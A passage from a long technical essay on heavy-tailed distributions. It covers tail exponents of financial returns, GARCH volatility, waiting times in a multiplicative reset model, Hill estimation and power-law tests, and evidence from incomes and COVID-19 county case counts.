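Most estimates of the tail index for asset returns lie between 2 and 4, and many are close to 3. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites an older review that gives a range of 2 to 5. It also cites estimates based on five-minute stock returns, which are 3.10 for gains and 2.84 for losses. It notes that returns depend on one another over time, which makes the estimates less precise than they look. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) finds that daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025 are consistent with a tail index of 3.

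The estimated tail exponent depends on where the tail is assumed to begin. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) gets about 2.5 for the absolute daily returns of the S&P index, rising towards 3 as it restricts the data to larger moves. *Multivariate Distributions in Non-Stationary Complex Systems II* (2024) describes the same pattern for individual stocks, with an exponent of about 2 for moderate returns and about 3 for very large ones. The variance is infinite at an exponent of 2, but at 3 it is finite and the sample variance converges to it at a slow but usable rate.

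Grobys's estimates of 1.5 to 2.0 for daily variances agree with these values, although he presents them as evidence against an exponent of 3. He compares the density exponent of the variances, 2.58 for the S&P 500, with the tail exponent of returns. Subtracting 1 gives the tail exponent of the variances, and doubling that gives the tail exponent of returns, because variances scale as squared returns. The result is 3.2 for the S&P 500 and 3.0 to 4.0 across the five markets.

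The evidence for Bitcoin is less clear. Grobys could not reject a power law for its variances, but *Scaling and shape of financial returns distributions* (2025) finds that a stretched exponential fits most of their tail, apart from some outliers. If so, every moment would be finite. Some currencies may have heavier tails than stocks. In *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026), Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen regard exponents between 1 and 2 as realistic for emerging-market exchange rates.

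In *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, Bouchaud (2026) writes that returns have fat tails, but that very large returns are rarer than the stable laws Mandelbrot proposed would predict. Mandelbrot had calculated that the tails of stable laws with α above about 1.5 at first fall faster than their final power law, so small samples overestimate the exponent. An estimate slightly above 2 therefore doesn't rule out infinite variance.

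### Volatility as random multiplication

Volatility, the standard deviation of returns, changes over time, and GARCH models (short for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) are a standard way to describe the changes. In the simplest version, the return on day t is √v_t times a random shock z_t with mean 0 and variance 1, and the variance v_t follows the rule

$$v_t=\omega+(a\,z_{t-1}^2+b)\,v_{t-1},$$

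where ω, a and b are constants. This is Kesten's process with the growth factor F = az² + b, so v has a power-law tail whose exponent k makes the mean of F^k equal 1. Returns then have the exponent 2k, as *Moments for self-normalized partial sums* (2026) notes, because the variance is on the scale of their squares. The shocks can be perfectly normal and the returns will still have a power-law tail.

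Take a = 0.1, b = 0.895 and normal shocks. The variance falls on the 69% of days when the shock is smaller than about one standard deviation, and a shock of four standard deviations multiplies it by 2.5. Large returns come from several big shocks in close succession, each multiplying a variance that is already high. The tail exponent depends strongly on the sum a + b, which determines how slowly a rise in volatility fades:

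| a + b (with a = 0.1) | Tail exponent of returns | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9 | 20ω |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 100ω |
| 0.995 | 3.1 | 200ω |
| 1 | 2 | infinite |

*New Approaches to Robust Inference on Market (Non-)Efficiency* (2020) gives three GARCH examples with tail exponents of 3, 2.89 and 2.24, and describes exponents from 2 to 4 as typical of developed markets. Estimates of a and b can have the same problem as estimates of a variance. *Stable limits of martingale transforms* shows that the errors in the usual estimates shrink more slowly than 1/√n when the shocks themselves have a tail exponent between 2 and 4.

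Two forecasters who estimate a + b as 0.99 and 0.995 would have difficulty showing from data which of them is right, but their long-run variances differ by a factor of two. Their forecasts for the near future barely differ. The expected variance h days ahead is

$$V+(a+b)^h\,(v-V),\qquad V=\frac{\omega}{1-a-b},$$

where v is the present variance. With ω = 0.01 and v = 4, the two forecasts are 3.71 and 3.90 ten days ahead, and 1.00 and 2.01 a thousand days ahead.

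### What correlations of squared returns can show

Analysts often measure the persistence of volatility by the autocorrelation of squared returns, which is the correlation between the squares on days a fixed number h apart. The denominator of the sample autocorrelation is close to the sum of the fourth powers of returns. If one day supplies 79% of that sum, as in the S&P 500, the sample autocorrelation mostly reflects how much the market moved h days before and h days after that day. When α is below 4, the squares have no true autocorrelation for the sample value to estimate.

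Error bars based on the normal distribution fail even for the ordinary autocorrelation of returns when α is below 4. *New Approaches to Robust Inference* avoids this problem by correlating each return with a low power of the previous day's return, keeping its sign. In its three examples, normal error bars are valid for powers below 0.5, 0.445 and 0.12, with heavier tails requiring lower powers.

Autocorrelations of absolute returns exist whenever the variance is finite, so they are a better measure of persistence. *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data* (2016) plots them for the S&P 500 at lags of up to 1,500 trading days and finds that they decay slowly. Bouchaud regards this long memory in the size of price moves as one of the main regularities of markets. It contradicts the independence that Mandelbrot assumed in his cotton model, although later research took the idea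 of persistence from the same paper.

### Why near-term volatility is still forecastable

Taleb blames the practical failure of GARCH models on their reliance on squares. But tomorrow's volatility can still be predicted when the long-run variance is uncertain, because volatility comes in clusters and today's level is a good guide to the next few days. The reset model also allows short-term forecasts. When x is 100, the standard deviation of the one-step forecast is 33, even though the long-run variance is infinite.

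Taleb's own data support this distinction. Across his 43 series, the average size of moves in one period predicted the average size in the next, but the total of moves beyond 7% in one year did not predict the total in the next. Much of the heavy tail also comes from changes in volatility that a model can track. After *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data* corrects returns for these changes, their kurtosis is only 4.5.

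Such forecasts work best once a turbulent period has begun. A GARCH variance rises only after a large shock, and Bouchaud notes that many large price moves follow no identifiable public news. More elaborate models may add little. After allowing for heavy tails, Frederiksen and colleagues could not show that simple rolling-window risk forecasts were worse than GARCH forecasts for emerging-market currencies.

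## Waiting times for extremes, and estimating the tail from a short series

Most of the mean in the running example comes from values that a short record doesn't contain. An exact formula gives the average time until such a value first appears, but the result depends strongly on α, which forecasters have to estimate from data.

### The average wait for a large value

Let T_m be the average number of steps that x, starting from 1, needs to reach μ^m for the first time. It first has to reach μ^(m−1), which takes T_(m−1) steps on average. The next step takes it to μ^m with probability 1 − r. With probability r it resets, and the whole climb starts again. Therefore

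$$T_m=T_{m-1}+1+r\,T_m .$$

Solving for T_m, and starting from T₀ = 0, gives a sum of powers of 1/(1 − r). For a level X = μ^M the result is

$$T_M=\frac{1}{r}\left[\frac{1}{(1-r)^{M}}-1\right]\approx\frac{X^{\alpha}}{r}.$$

Montero and Villarroel derived this on the logarithmic scale, and Zanette and Manrubia restate it for x. The approximate form also follows from counting bursts. A burst reaches X with probability X^(−α), so reaching X takes X^α bursts on average, and each lasts 1/r steps on average.

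In the running example, x takes about 20,700 steps on average to reach 1,000. (Because x changes by 10% at a time, the first value it can take above 1,000 is 1,051, and the exact average wait for that value is 21,900 steps.) Doubling the threshold X multiplies the wait by 2^α, here 2.15, so x takes about 44,600 steps to reach 2,000. Zanette and Manrubia write in their closing discussion that the wait for an event twice as large is 2^α steps longer, but it is actually 2^α times as long.

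Individual waits vary widely around the average. Every burst has the same small chance of reaching X, so for large X the waiting time is close to exponentially distributed. For a value of 1,000, one wait in ten is shorter than about 2,200 steps, and one in ten is longer than about 47,600.

Waits between records are even more uneven. Montero and Villarroel show that after a record of μ^(m−1), the next record takes (1 − r)^(−m) steps on average. After x first reaches 1,051, the average wait is about 2,400 steps. But nine times out of ten the next record comes at the next step, because x keeps growing. In the remaining cases x falls back to 1 and needs another 24,300 steps on average.

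The wait has α in an exponent, so a small error in α matters more at higher levels. The table keeps r at 0.1 and moves α up or down by 0.1, which corresponds to growth of 9.1% or 11.0% per step instead of 10%.

| Level X | Average wait if α = 1.01 | α = 1.11 (running example) | α = 1.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 117 | 150 |
| 100 | 1,020 | 1,620 | 2,570 |
| 1,000 | 10,400 | 20,700 | 41,300 |
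| 1 million | 10.8 million | 42.9 million | 171 million |

An error of 0.1 in the estimated tail exponent halves or doubles the predicted wait for a level of 1,000, and changes the predicted wait for a level of a million by a factor of four.

### Why independent draws get there sooner

An independent draw from the long-run distribution is at least X with probability X^(−α), so it takes X^α draws on average to get a value that large. For X = 1,000, that is about 2,070 draws. The process takes 1/r times as many steps, or ten times as many in the running example.

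Zanette and Manrubia print this ratio as 1/r², or 100. They count the draws until one equals X exactly, on the condition that all earlier draws were lower. Let S = (1 − r)^M be the chance that a draw is at least X. The chance that it equals X is then rS, and their average is

$$\sum_{n\ge1} n\,(1-S)^{n-1}\,rS=\frac{r}{S}=r\,X^{\alpha}.$$

The probabilities in this sum add up to r instead of 1 because the sum leaves out the cases, a share 1 − r, in which the first draw to reach at least X is above X. Dividing by r corrects this and gives X^α draws, and the ratio becomes 1/r. The printed formula also implies that a value of 1,000 turns up after 207 draws on average, which can't be right because only one draw in 2,070 is that large.

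The factor of ten comes from clustering. In the long run, the process and the independent draws are above X equally often. But once the process passes X, it stays there until the next reset, which comes 1/r steps later on average. Its values above X therefore come in runs of about ten, and the gaps between runs are ten times as long as the gaps between independent draws above X.

Statisticians measure this clustering by the extremal index, θ. *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (Drees, 2007) explains that, for large n, the highest of n successive values behaves like the highest of θn independent draws. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) summarises a 1983 result by Leadbetter that values above a high level come in groups with an average size of 1/θ. In the reset model θ equals r, so the highest value in 10,000 steps of the running example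 is about as high as the highest of 1,000 independent draws, one for each burst.

Average cluster size depends on how one samples the clusters. Janßen and Segers (2022), in *Invariance properties of limiting point processes and applications to clusters of extremes*, point out that 1/θ is the average over clusters, not the average size of the cluster around a randomly chosen extreme value. Long clusters contain more values, so a randomly chosen value is more likely to lie in a long one. In the running example, the average length is 10 steps over all runs above X, but (2 − r)/r = 19 steps for the run around a randomly chosen step above X.

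With real data, researchers have to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) uses a simple definition that splits the series into blocks of equal length and treats the extreme values within a block as one cluster. The reset model doesn't require this choice, because a reset ends every cluster.

### Estimating the reset probability from 1,000 steps

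Suppose a forecaster knows that the reset model is correct and has a record of 1,000 steps. A single growth step reveals μ, so only r is unknown, and the natural estimate is the number of resets divided by the number of steps. As Monthus (2020), in *Large deviations for Markov processes with stochastic resetting*, notes, the number of resets follows a binomial distribution if the reset probability is constant. The standard error of the estimate is

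$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{T}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{1000}}\approx0.0095 .$$

The standard error is less than a tenth of r. The table shows what the model implies if the estimate is one standard error too low, exactly right or one standard error too high.

| Implied quantity | r = 0.0905 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.1095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent α | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Chance that x is at least 10 | 9.3% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
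| Average wait for 1,000 | 11,200 steps | 21,900 steps | 43,300 steps |
| Long-run mean | infinite | 10 | 5.4 |

The forecaster can usefully estimate the chance that x is at least 10, and can estimate the wait for x to reach 1,000 to within a factor of two. But the long-run mean could be almost anything from 5.4 upwards, because the explosion threshold, r = 0.0909, is within one standard error of the true value of r. In about one record in six, the estimate of r falls below the threshold, so the implied mean is infinite.

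The error in the estimate of r shrinks at the usual square-root rate as the record gets longer. Near r = 0.1, an error of 0.001 in r changes the long-run mean by about 1, or 10%. Reducing the standard error of r to 0.001 takes about 90,000 steps, while the raw average would need about 300 billion to estimate the mean to within 10%. Counting resets needs far fewer steps because it uses every burst, including the short ones, and the model then gives the frequency of the long ones.

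If growth varies, its average must be estimated as well as r. In the earlier example, each growth step adds either 20% or nothing, with equal probability. A record of 1,000 steps contains about 900 growth steps, so the estimated average growth factor has a standard error of 0.0033. This error alone makes the long-run mean uncertain by about 3, compared with about 9.5 from the uncertainty in r.

### When the model is slightly wrong

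The gain over the raw average depends entirely on the model being right at sizes the record hardly covers. Suppose the reset probability is 0.1 while x is below 100 but falls to 0.08 above that. Then (1 − r)μ is 1.012 at large sizes, which is above the explosion threshold, so the long-run mean is infinite. A typical record of 1,000 steps contains about six steps above 100 and fewer than one reset among them. Noticing the difference would take well over 100,000 steps. Until then, a forecaster who counts resets would report a finite mean with a shrinking error bar.

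Drees tested the same trade-off on a different kind of series, in which each of 2,000 values is 0.8 times the previous one plus a random shock with a power-law tail. He compared two ways of estimating the level that the series exceeds 0.1% of the time. In the first, he fitted the correct model, estimated the tail of the shocks and calculated the tail of the series from that. In the second, he estimated the tail directly from the series, without using the model. He then added a small logarithmic term to the process, so the fitted model was no longer quite correct. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error of each method.

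| Tail exponent of the shocks | Process | Error, using the model | Error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | as the model assumes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| 2 | with the extra term | 14.9 | 11.9 |
| 3.3 | as the model assumes | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 3.3 | with the extra term | 15.4 | 2.1 |

With the correct model, the model-based method was much better than the direct method in one case and slightly worse in the other. With the extra term it was worse in both, and in the second case its error was seven times as large. Standard tests could hardly detect the extra term. Two tests with a 5% false-alarm rate detected it in less than 6% of series, and a third in at most 13%.

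Drees concludes that direct estimates are preferable in most applications. The argument is stronger for multiplicative processes, because their tail exponent depends on the whole distribution of the growth factor, ordinary steps as well as extreme ones. The reset model makes this dependence look simpler than it is, because its growth factor takes only one value between resets.

### The Hill estimator

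The standard direct method is the Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill published in 1975. If x follows a power law above a threshold u, then ln(x/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Averaging these logarithms over the k values above u gives an estimate of 1/α:

$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{x_i}{u},\qquad \text{standard error of }\hat\alpha\approx\frac{\hat\alpha}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

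With 100 independent values above the threshold, the standard error is 10% of the estimate. Taking logarithms keeps a single huge value from dominating the average, so the method works even when the mean of x is infinite.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, show that this is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. They compared it with the older practice of fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. For 10,000 simulated values with a tail exponent of 1.5, maximum likelihood gave 1.50 ± 0.02. Two straight-line fits to histograms gave 0.39 ± 0.05 and 0.19 ± 0.02, so their standard errors were far smaller than their actual errors. Fitting a line to the cumulative distribution gave much better estimates of 1.48 and 1.49.

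The threshold u is harder to choose. If it is too low, the estimate includes values that don't follow the power law, and if it is too high, few values remain. Many researchers plot the estimate against the threshold and look for a flat stretch. Clauset and colleagues instead fit a power law above each candidate threshold and keep the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. In their simulations, this rule worked well with about 1,000 or more values in the tail.

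*On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) shows that the share of the data the rule keeps stays random however large the sample is, even when all the data follow a power law and it would be best to keep everything. According to the review *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), the rule tends to choose thresholds that are too high, and the resulting exponents have larger errors than Hill estimates with a well-chosen threshold.

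The exponent may also change over time, for instance if resets become rarer. *Time-Varying Tails* (2026) adapts the Hill estimator by giving more weight to observations close to the date of interest. It compares all observations with one threshold for that date, because using a separate threshold for each would raise the estimator's variance by about 7% with a common choice of weights. A drawback of any local estimate is that it uses fewer values.

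### Clustered extremes carry less information

The standard error α/√k is valid for independent values but too small when extremes cluster. Drees gives a formula for the variance of the Hill estimator when each value is a random multiple of the previous one plus a random amount. His conditions exclude the running example, because its resets multiply x by zero and its growth factor is constant. But a direct calculation for the reset model gives the same result as his formula. The variance is (2 − r)/r times that for independent values, or 19 times in the running example. This factor is also the average length of the run of extremes around a randomly chosen extreme value, because the variance grows with the number of other extremes in the same run.

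For the running example, the correct standard error is about 4.4 times the textbook one. With all 1,000 values of a record, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 0.035 for α, counting resets instead of values gives 0.11, and the true error is about 0.15. A forecaster who doubts the model, however, would not assume that the power law starts at 1. With a threshold of 10, about 72 values remain, in only about seven runs, and the standard error is 0.57. The record is then compatible with tail exponents from about 0.5 to 1.7, so it provides little evidence on whether the mean is finite.

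A common remedy is declustering, which keeps only the highest value of each run. This improves the estimate in the reset model because the peak of a run determines all its other values above the threshold. Those values add no information, and including them gives long runs too much weight. With n runs, the peaks alone give a relative standard error of 1/√n, compared with about 1.4/√n for all the values. Drees recommends declustering where extremes form short, clearly separate groups. For wave heights off the Dutch coast, for example, researchers kept one maximum per storm. Declustering works less well for financial returns, whose turbulent periods are long and have no clear boundaries.

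### Testing whether a power law fits

The Hill estimator returns an exponent for any data, even data that don't follow a power law, so Clauset and colleagues add a test. They measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the data and the fitted power law, generate many artificial data sets from that power law, and fit each of those in the same way. The p-value is the share of artificial sets that lie further from their own fit than the real data do from theirs. They reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. With 100 values, the test usually could not reject a power law even for data from a lognormal or an exponential distribution, so a high p-value is weak support when there are few data.

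Of 24 data sets that researchers had thought followed power laws, 17 passed the test. Newman had earlier estimated tail exponents for several of these, and the table lists both sets of exponents side by side.

| Quantity | Newman's estimate | Clauset and colleagues | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Phone calls | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.63 |
| US cities | 1.30 | 1.37 | 0.76 |
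| US family names | 0.94 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Citations | 2.04 | 2.16 | 0.20 |
| Web hits | 1.40 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Net worth of the richest Americans | 1.09 | 1.3 | 0.00 |
| Earthquakes | 2.04 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Between analyses, the mean changes from finite to infinite for word frequency and from infinite to finite for family names. The data are largely the same, so much of the difference probably comes from where each analysis starts the tail. For earthquakes and web hits, the pure power law fails the test, and a power law with an exponential cutoff, which makes every moment finite, fits much better.

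This test also assumes independent values. In *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, Gerlach and Altmann (2019) generated a series of 100,000 values that follows a power law exactly in the long run, but each value depends on the one before. The test rejected the power law almost every time. Values were independent only when about 407 steps apart, so the 100,000 values were equivalent to about 245 independent ones. When Gerlach and Altmann shuffled the series and tested 245 random values from it, the rejection rate fell to the intended 5%.

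Real data gave similar results. Gerlach and Altmann studied about 60,000 earthquakes in Southern California, whose magnitudes should follow an exponential distribution, which corresponds to a power law for energy. The standard test rejected this law. But magnitudes stayed correlated over as many as 791 successive earthquakes, so the catalogue held only about as much information as 75 independent earthquakes. With a sample that small, the test no longer rejected the law. This is little evidence for the law, since 75 values can rule out very little, and Gerlach and Altmann warn that failing to reject a law never confirms it. Even with their correction, the test still rejected the law proposed for the number of connections per node in an Internet network.

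Large samples cause the opposite problem. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* notes that often, bigger data sets confirm the visual pattern that led people to propose a law, yet tests reject the law because, with enough data, they can detect any small deviation. It suggests comparing simple models with one another instead of testing one in isolation.

### Power law or lognormal

The main alternative to a power law is the lognormal distribution. *Gibrat's law for cities* (Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette, 2009) explains why the two look alike: the lognormal density can be written as a power law whose exponent changes slowly with x. If ln x has standard deviation σ, the exponent rises by ln λ / (2σ²) when x grows by a factor λ. With σ = 3.4, it changes by only 0.3 while x grows a thousandfold, so a log-log plot looks straight. With σ = 1.25, it changes by 1.5 over a factor of 100, and the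 curvature is easier to see.

Clauset and colleagues compared the power law with the lognormal using a likelihood ratio, which shows which distribution makes the observed data more probable. They could rule out the lognormal for only one of their 24 data sets, the sizes of web downloads, and the power law fitted that one poorly. For four others, including earthquakes and phone calls, the lognormal fitted significantly better. They write that it is "extremely difficult to tell the difference" between the two. They found the power law convincing only for the frequency of words.

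Researchers have long disputed how the sizes of US cities are distributed. Jan Eeckhout reported in 2004 that the sizes of all places in the 2000 census follow a lognormal distribution, and Moshe Levy replied that the largest 0.6% follow a power law. Malevergne and colleagues argued that both had used weak tests, and applied a stronger one. If sizes x above a threshold u follow a power law, ln(x/u) is exponentially distributed, so its standard deviation equals its mean. If they follow a lognormal distribution, the standard deviation is smaller than the mean. The test uses the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, and no other unbiased test is better at detecting a lognormal tail. They found that the power law held only for about the 1,000 largest cities, with a tail exponent of 1.4 ± 0.1.

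The test shows that the data give no reason to prefer a lognormal tail, but it does not exclude one, so Malevergne and colleagues go too far when they write that this settles the question. As *Truncated lognormal distributions and scaling* (2019) points out, the power law is a special case of a lognormal that starts at a threshold. The lognormal therefore always fits at least as well, and one with a large σ is practically the same as a power law over the observed range. They do exclude the particular lognormal that Eeckhout fitted to all cities, with σ = 1.25. Hill estimates for samples drawn from it kept drifting with the threshold, while those for the real cities levelled off.

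Growth in proportion to size can produce either lognormal or power-law distributions. In *Power-law and log-normal avalanche size statistics in random growth processes*, Polizzi, Pérez-Reche and colleagues (2021) studied the total of all values that a randomly multiplying quantity takes over its lifetime, without resets. If the logarithm of the growth factor is positive on average, this total follows a lognormal distribution that keeps spreading. If the logarithm is negative on average but the mean of the squared growth factor is above 1, the total has a power-law tail with an exponent between 0 and 2. If that mean is below 1, the total has finite variance and often looks lognormal. A modest change in average growth can move a system between these cases.

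The choice between a power law and a lognormal matters most for levels beyond the data. The lognormal that gives the same chances of exceeding 10 and 100 as the running example's power law has σ of about 2.1. In 10,000 independent draws, about 60 would exceed 100 under either distribution. About five would exceed 1,000 under the power law and about two under the lognormal, a difference that chance could easily produce. If extremes cluster equally under both, the average wait for a value of 1,000 is about 20,700 steps under the power law and about 60,000 under the lognormal. For a value of a million, the wait under the lognormal is about 60,000 times as long as under the power law.

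## Evidence from incomes, epidemics, prices and populations

The strongest test of the reset model checks that growth and resets don't depend on size, then compares the power-law exponent implied by their rates with the measured one. A study of COVID-19 cases in US counties comes closest to this. Income studies test parts of the model. For food prices and wild populations, the model is still only an analogy.

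### Resets in income data

In models of income, a reset usually means that a worker retires or loses a job and someone on a starting income takes their place. Nirei and Souma (2004), in *Income Distribution and Stochastic Multiplicative Process with Reset Event*, applied this idea to post-war Japan, where the tail of personal incomes kept an exponent of about 2. They used the rate at which companies defaulted on their funding as the reset rate, and the model then reproduced the observed exponent.

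The reset rate came from outside the income data, so the result is more than a curve fit. But the rate is based on company defaults, which are only a proxy for what happens to a person's income. With steady growth, α is the reset rate divided by the growth rate, so a reset rate that is 50% too high makes α 50% too high. The model also applies to few people. *A Two Factor Model of Income Distribution Dynamics* (Nirei and Souma) uses 40 years of US and Japanese tax data and reports that incomes follow an exponential distribution up to about the 90th percentile and a power law only in the top 1%. This later model treats income from work and income from assets separately.

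Stojkoski, Jolakoski and colleagues (2021), in *Income inequality and mobility in geometric Brownian motion with stochastic resetting*, fitted a reset model with random growth to US incomes from 1977 to 2015. Their reset rate for each year is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who lost or left a job. They chose each year's growth rate and volatility so that a simulated economy of a million workers matched the real top 1% share of income, and did the same for the top 10%. The fitted shares account for over 95% of the variation in the real ones. In almost every year the fitted growth rate is above the reset rate, so α is below 1 and the model's long-run mean income is infinite.

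The close fit is weak evidence, because the model has two adjustable numbers for each year and only one number to match. The exponent also disagrees with direct measurements of income tails, which Stojkoski and colleagues note usually give an α between 1 and 2. Treating job loss as a reset is doubtful too, since a well-paid worker who changes jobs rarely starts again at the bottom.

### Moving up the income ladder

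The same model also predicts income mobility. Economists often measure how persistent incomes are by regressing log income on log income some years earlier. Stojkoski and colleagues show that in the long run the slope of this regression is e^(−rΔ), where r is the reset rate and Δ is the number of years between the two incomes. If careers last 30 years on average, the slope over ten years is 0.72, whatever the growth rate or volatility. Fewer resets make incomes more persistent and the tail heavier, which matches the observation that unequal countries tend to have less mobility. When α is below 2, measured inequality varies so much that this relationship is hard to see.

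Jolakoski, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *The fate of the American dream*, compared the model with a table of how Americans moved between tenths of the income distribution from 1989 to 1998. The model accounts for 83% of the variation between the table's cells. They chose the parameters to fit that same table, but a few parameters can't be adjusted to match just any table of a hundred cells, so this is better evidence than the fit to income shares.

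Their formula for the average time to reach a given income generalises the waiting time in the reset model. In that model, a worker who starts at the reset income of 1 takes (X^α − 1)/r years on average to reach X. They estimate that reaching the top 1% from the 95th percentile took about 700 years in 1999, with a very wide margin of error. A reset in the model replaces the worker with a younger one, so this wait spans many successive workers rather than one career. They also estimate that, since 1978, fewer than 2% of workers in the bottom tenth could have reached the top 1% within 20 years, which is easier to interpret.

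Jolakoski and colleagues also calculate that, since 1988, the reset rate has been higher than the rate that minimises these waits, and they suggest policies to lower it. Their advice follows from a formula with a fixed income target, but the threshold for the top 1% rises when resets become rarer. With steady growth, X^α at that threshold is 100, so the average wait to reach it from the bottom is 99/r, and lowering the reset rate r makes the wait longer.

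### How fast a tail can change

A model may give the right tail exponent, α, in the long run but take far too long to reach it. Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016) tested models for this problem in *The Dynamics of Inequality*. From the share of the top 1%'s income that goes to the top 0.1%, they estimated 1/α for the United States at 0.39 in 1973 and 0.66 in 2012. The exponent therefore fell from about 2.6 to 1.5 in 39 years, and the variance implied by the tail went from finite to infinite.

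In their standard model, log income drifts and fluctuates at random, growth does not depend on income, and workers retire at a constant rate. After a permanent change in growth, the gap between the current distribution and its new long-run form has a half-life of ln 2 divided by the retirement rate, or about 21 years for an average career of 30 years. Higher moments converge more slowly, as in the running example. With parameters chosen to match US data, the half-life is about 40 years for the mean and approaches 100 years for moments of order close to α.

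Without noise, this is the continuous-time reset model that the economist Josef Steindl studied in 1965, and the whole path has an exact solution. Suppose income growth rises from 1.3% to 2.2% a year, which changes the long-run exponent from 2.6 to 1.5. Workers who started after the change follow the new power law. Those who started earlier all earn more and keep the old exponent, and their share shrinks as e^(−t/30), where t is the number of years since the change. The new exponent therefore reaches the threshold of the top 10% after 69 years, the top 1% after 138 years and the top 0.1% after 207 years. Top incomes start rising immediately, but all by the same factor, so the slope of the tail stays the same.

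When Gabaix and colleagues raised the yearly variance of income growth from 0.01 to 0.025, roughly in line with estimates for the US, the simulated top 1% share still rose far more slowly than the real one. Adding sudden jumps in income slowed the tail's adjustment further. The gap was smaller when they used wages alone instead of total income, but it remained. Models of firms also adjust slowly, which they illustrate with the economist Erzo Luttmer's summary, "Gibrat implies 750-year-old firms."

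They propose two changes, both of which drop the assumption that growth is independent of income. In the first, some workers' incomes grow very fast for spells that last six years on average. Raising this group's growth advantage from 5 to 13 percentage points a year reproduces the rise in top incomes. In the second, changes in the price of skill stretch all log incomes by the same factor, so the highest incomes gain the most. The exponent then changes at once, and a 69% stretch lowers it from 2.6 to 1.5. Both changes have some support. Groups of workers differ in average growth by as much as 23 log points a year, and top incomes rise more in booms and fall more in recessions than other incomes do. But data on how long fast growth lasts are poor, and they describe their calculations as suggestive.

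The result also casts doubt on other fits. If tails take decades to respond, today's tail reflects past growth and reset rates as well as present ones. An exponent calculated from current rates should match the data only if those rates have been steady for a long time. Slow adjustment may also explain why the fit of Stojkoski and colleagues gave an α below 1, because a slow model needs very fast growth to make the top share rise as quickly as it did.

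Death does not fully reset wealth, because people inherit it. Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues, in *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, followed Norwegian households from 1993 to 2019 and asked why the richest 0.1% had so much more wealth than the median household between the ages of 45 and 64. Higher saving rates explain 36% of the difference, inheritances 31%, higher returns 28% and income from work 5%. Inheritance and differences in how fast households' wealth grows both make the tail heavier than the simple reset model predicts.

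### COVID-19 cases in US counties

In the early weeks of an epidemic, the number of cases grows roughly in proportion to its size. The virus reaches counties at different times. Although counties don't reset, the number of days since a county's first case, measured on any given day, plays the same role as the number of steps since the last reset.

Beare and Toda (2020), in *On the emergence of a power law in the distribution of COVID-19*, studied the 2,121 US counties that had reported at least one case by 31 March 2020. They first tested whether cases grew in proportion to their number. For each of 28 days in March, they regressed the next day's growth on the number of cases, the previous day's growth and the time since the first case. All three coefficients were close to zero, and cases grew by about 18% a day on average. At that point fewer than 0.06% of Americans had a confirmed case,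 so a shortage of people left to infect was not yet slowing growth.

The distribution of times since each county's first case had a hump, rather than the exponential shape that the textbook model requires, because the virus had already reached two thirds of counties and few new ones remained. But the only feature of this distribution that affects the exponent α is how quickly its right-hand tail falls. In that tail, each additional day multiplied the number of counties by 0.825, which corresponds to a reset probability r of 0.175. Using this value and the measured distribution of growth rates in the condition (1 − r)⟨F^α⟩ = 1 gave an α of 0.936, compared with a Hill estimate of 0.930 from the 6% of counties with the most cases.

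This is the best test of the mechanism so far, because the growth rates and starting dates came from daily records, not from the shape of the tail. The agreement in the second decimal is luck, since the Hill estimate has a standard error of 0.081. The data are also compatible with an exponent of exactly 1, which many other models predict. New York City had far more cases than the model implies, although some of the excess may be residents of neighbouring Nassau County treated in the city.

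Beare and Toda conclude that the highest case numbers can be explained without special features of counties, except perhaps in New York. This goes further than their evidence, because the model takes the date of each county's first case as given, and a county's size or travel links may well have determined that date.

Blasius (2020), in *Power-law distribution in the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases*, used the same idea with a simpler calculation. If the number of affected countries grows exponentially at rate s and cases within each country grow at rate g, the tail exponent is s/g. Blasius fitted a power law with an upper limit to the case counts of all places with at least one case. The table converts the density exponents from that fit to tail exponents.

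| Data | Cases fitted | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US counties, 31 March (Beare and Toda) | top 6% of counties | 0.936 | 0.930 ± 0.081 |
| US counties, 31 March (Blasius) | all counties with cases | not calculated | 0.49 ± 0.01 |
| Countries, 22 March (Blasius) | all countries with cases | 0.15 | 0.14 ± 0.01 |

The two county estimates differ by almost a factor of two, although they describe nearly the same data. The hump explains at least part of this difference. Counties with a recent first case were rarer than they would have been under exponential spread, so there were fewer small counts and the lower part of the distribution was flatter. Fitting the whole range mixes this flatter part with the steeper tail.

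The match for countries is much weaker evidence than the first row. Blasius set s at 0.03 a day by drawing an exponential curve through arrival dates that came in two waves. He set g at 0.2 from an assumed doubling time of 3.5 days. With s at 0.04, the prediction would be 0.20. Blasius calls the exponential curve a gross oversimplification and acknowledges that a strict statistical test would always reject the truncated power law.

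The random-stopping model is unusually easy to test on epidemics because the date of the first case is on record. Beare and Toda point out that the age of a city, a firm or a family fortune is hard to define. They cite limited evidence that the ages of cities and firms are roughly exponentially distributed, as the model requires.

### Food prices

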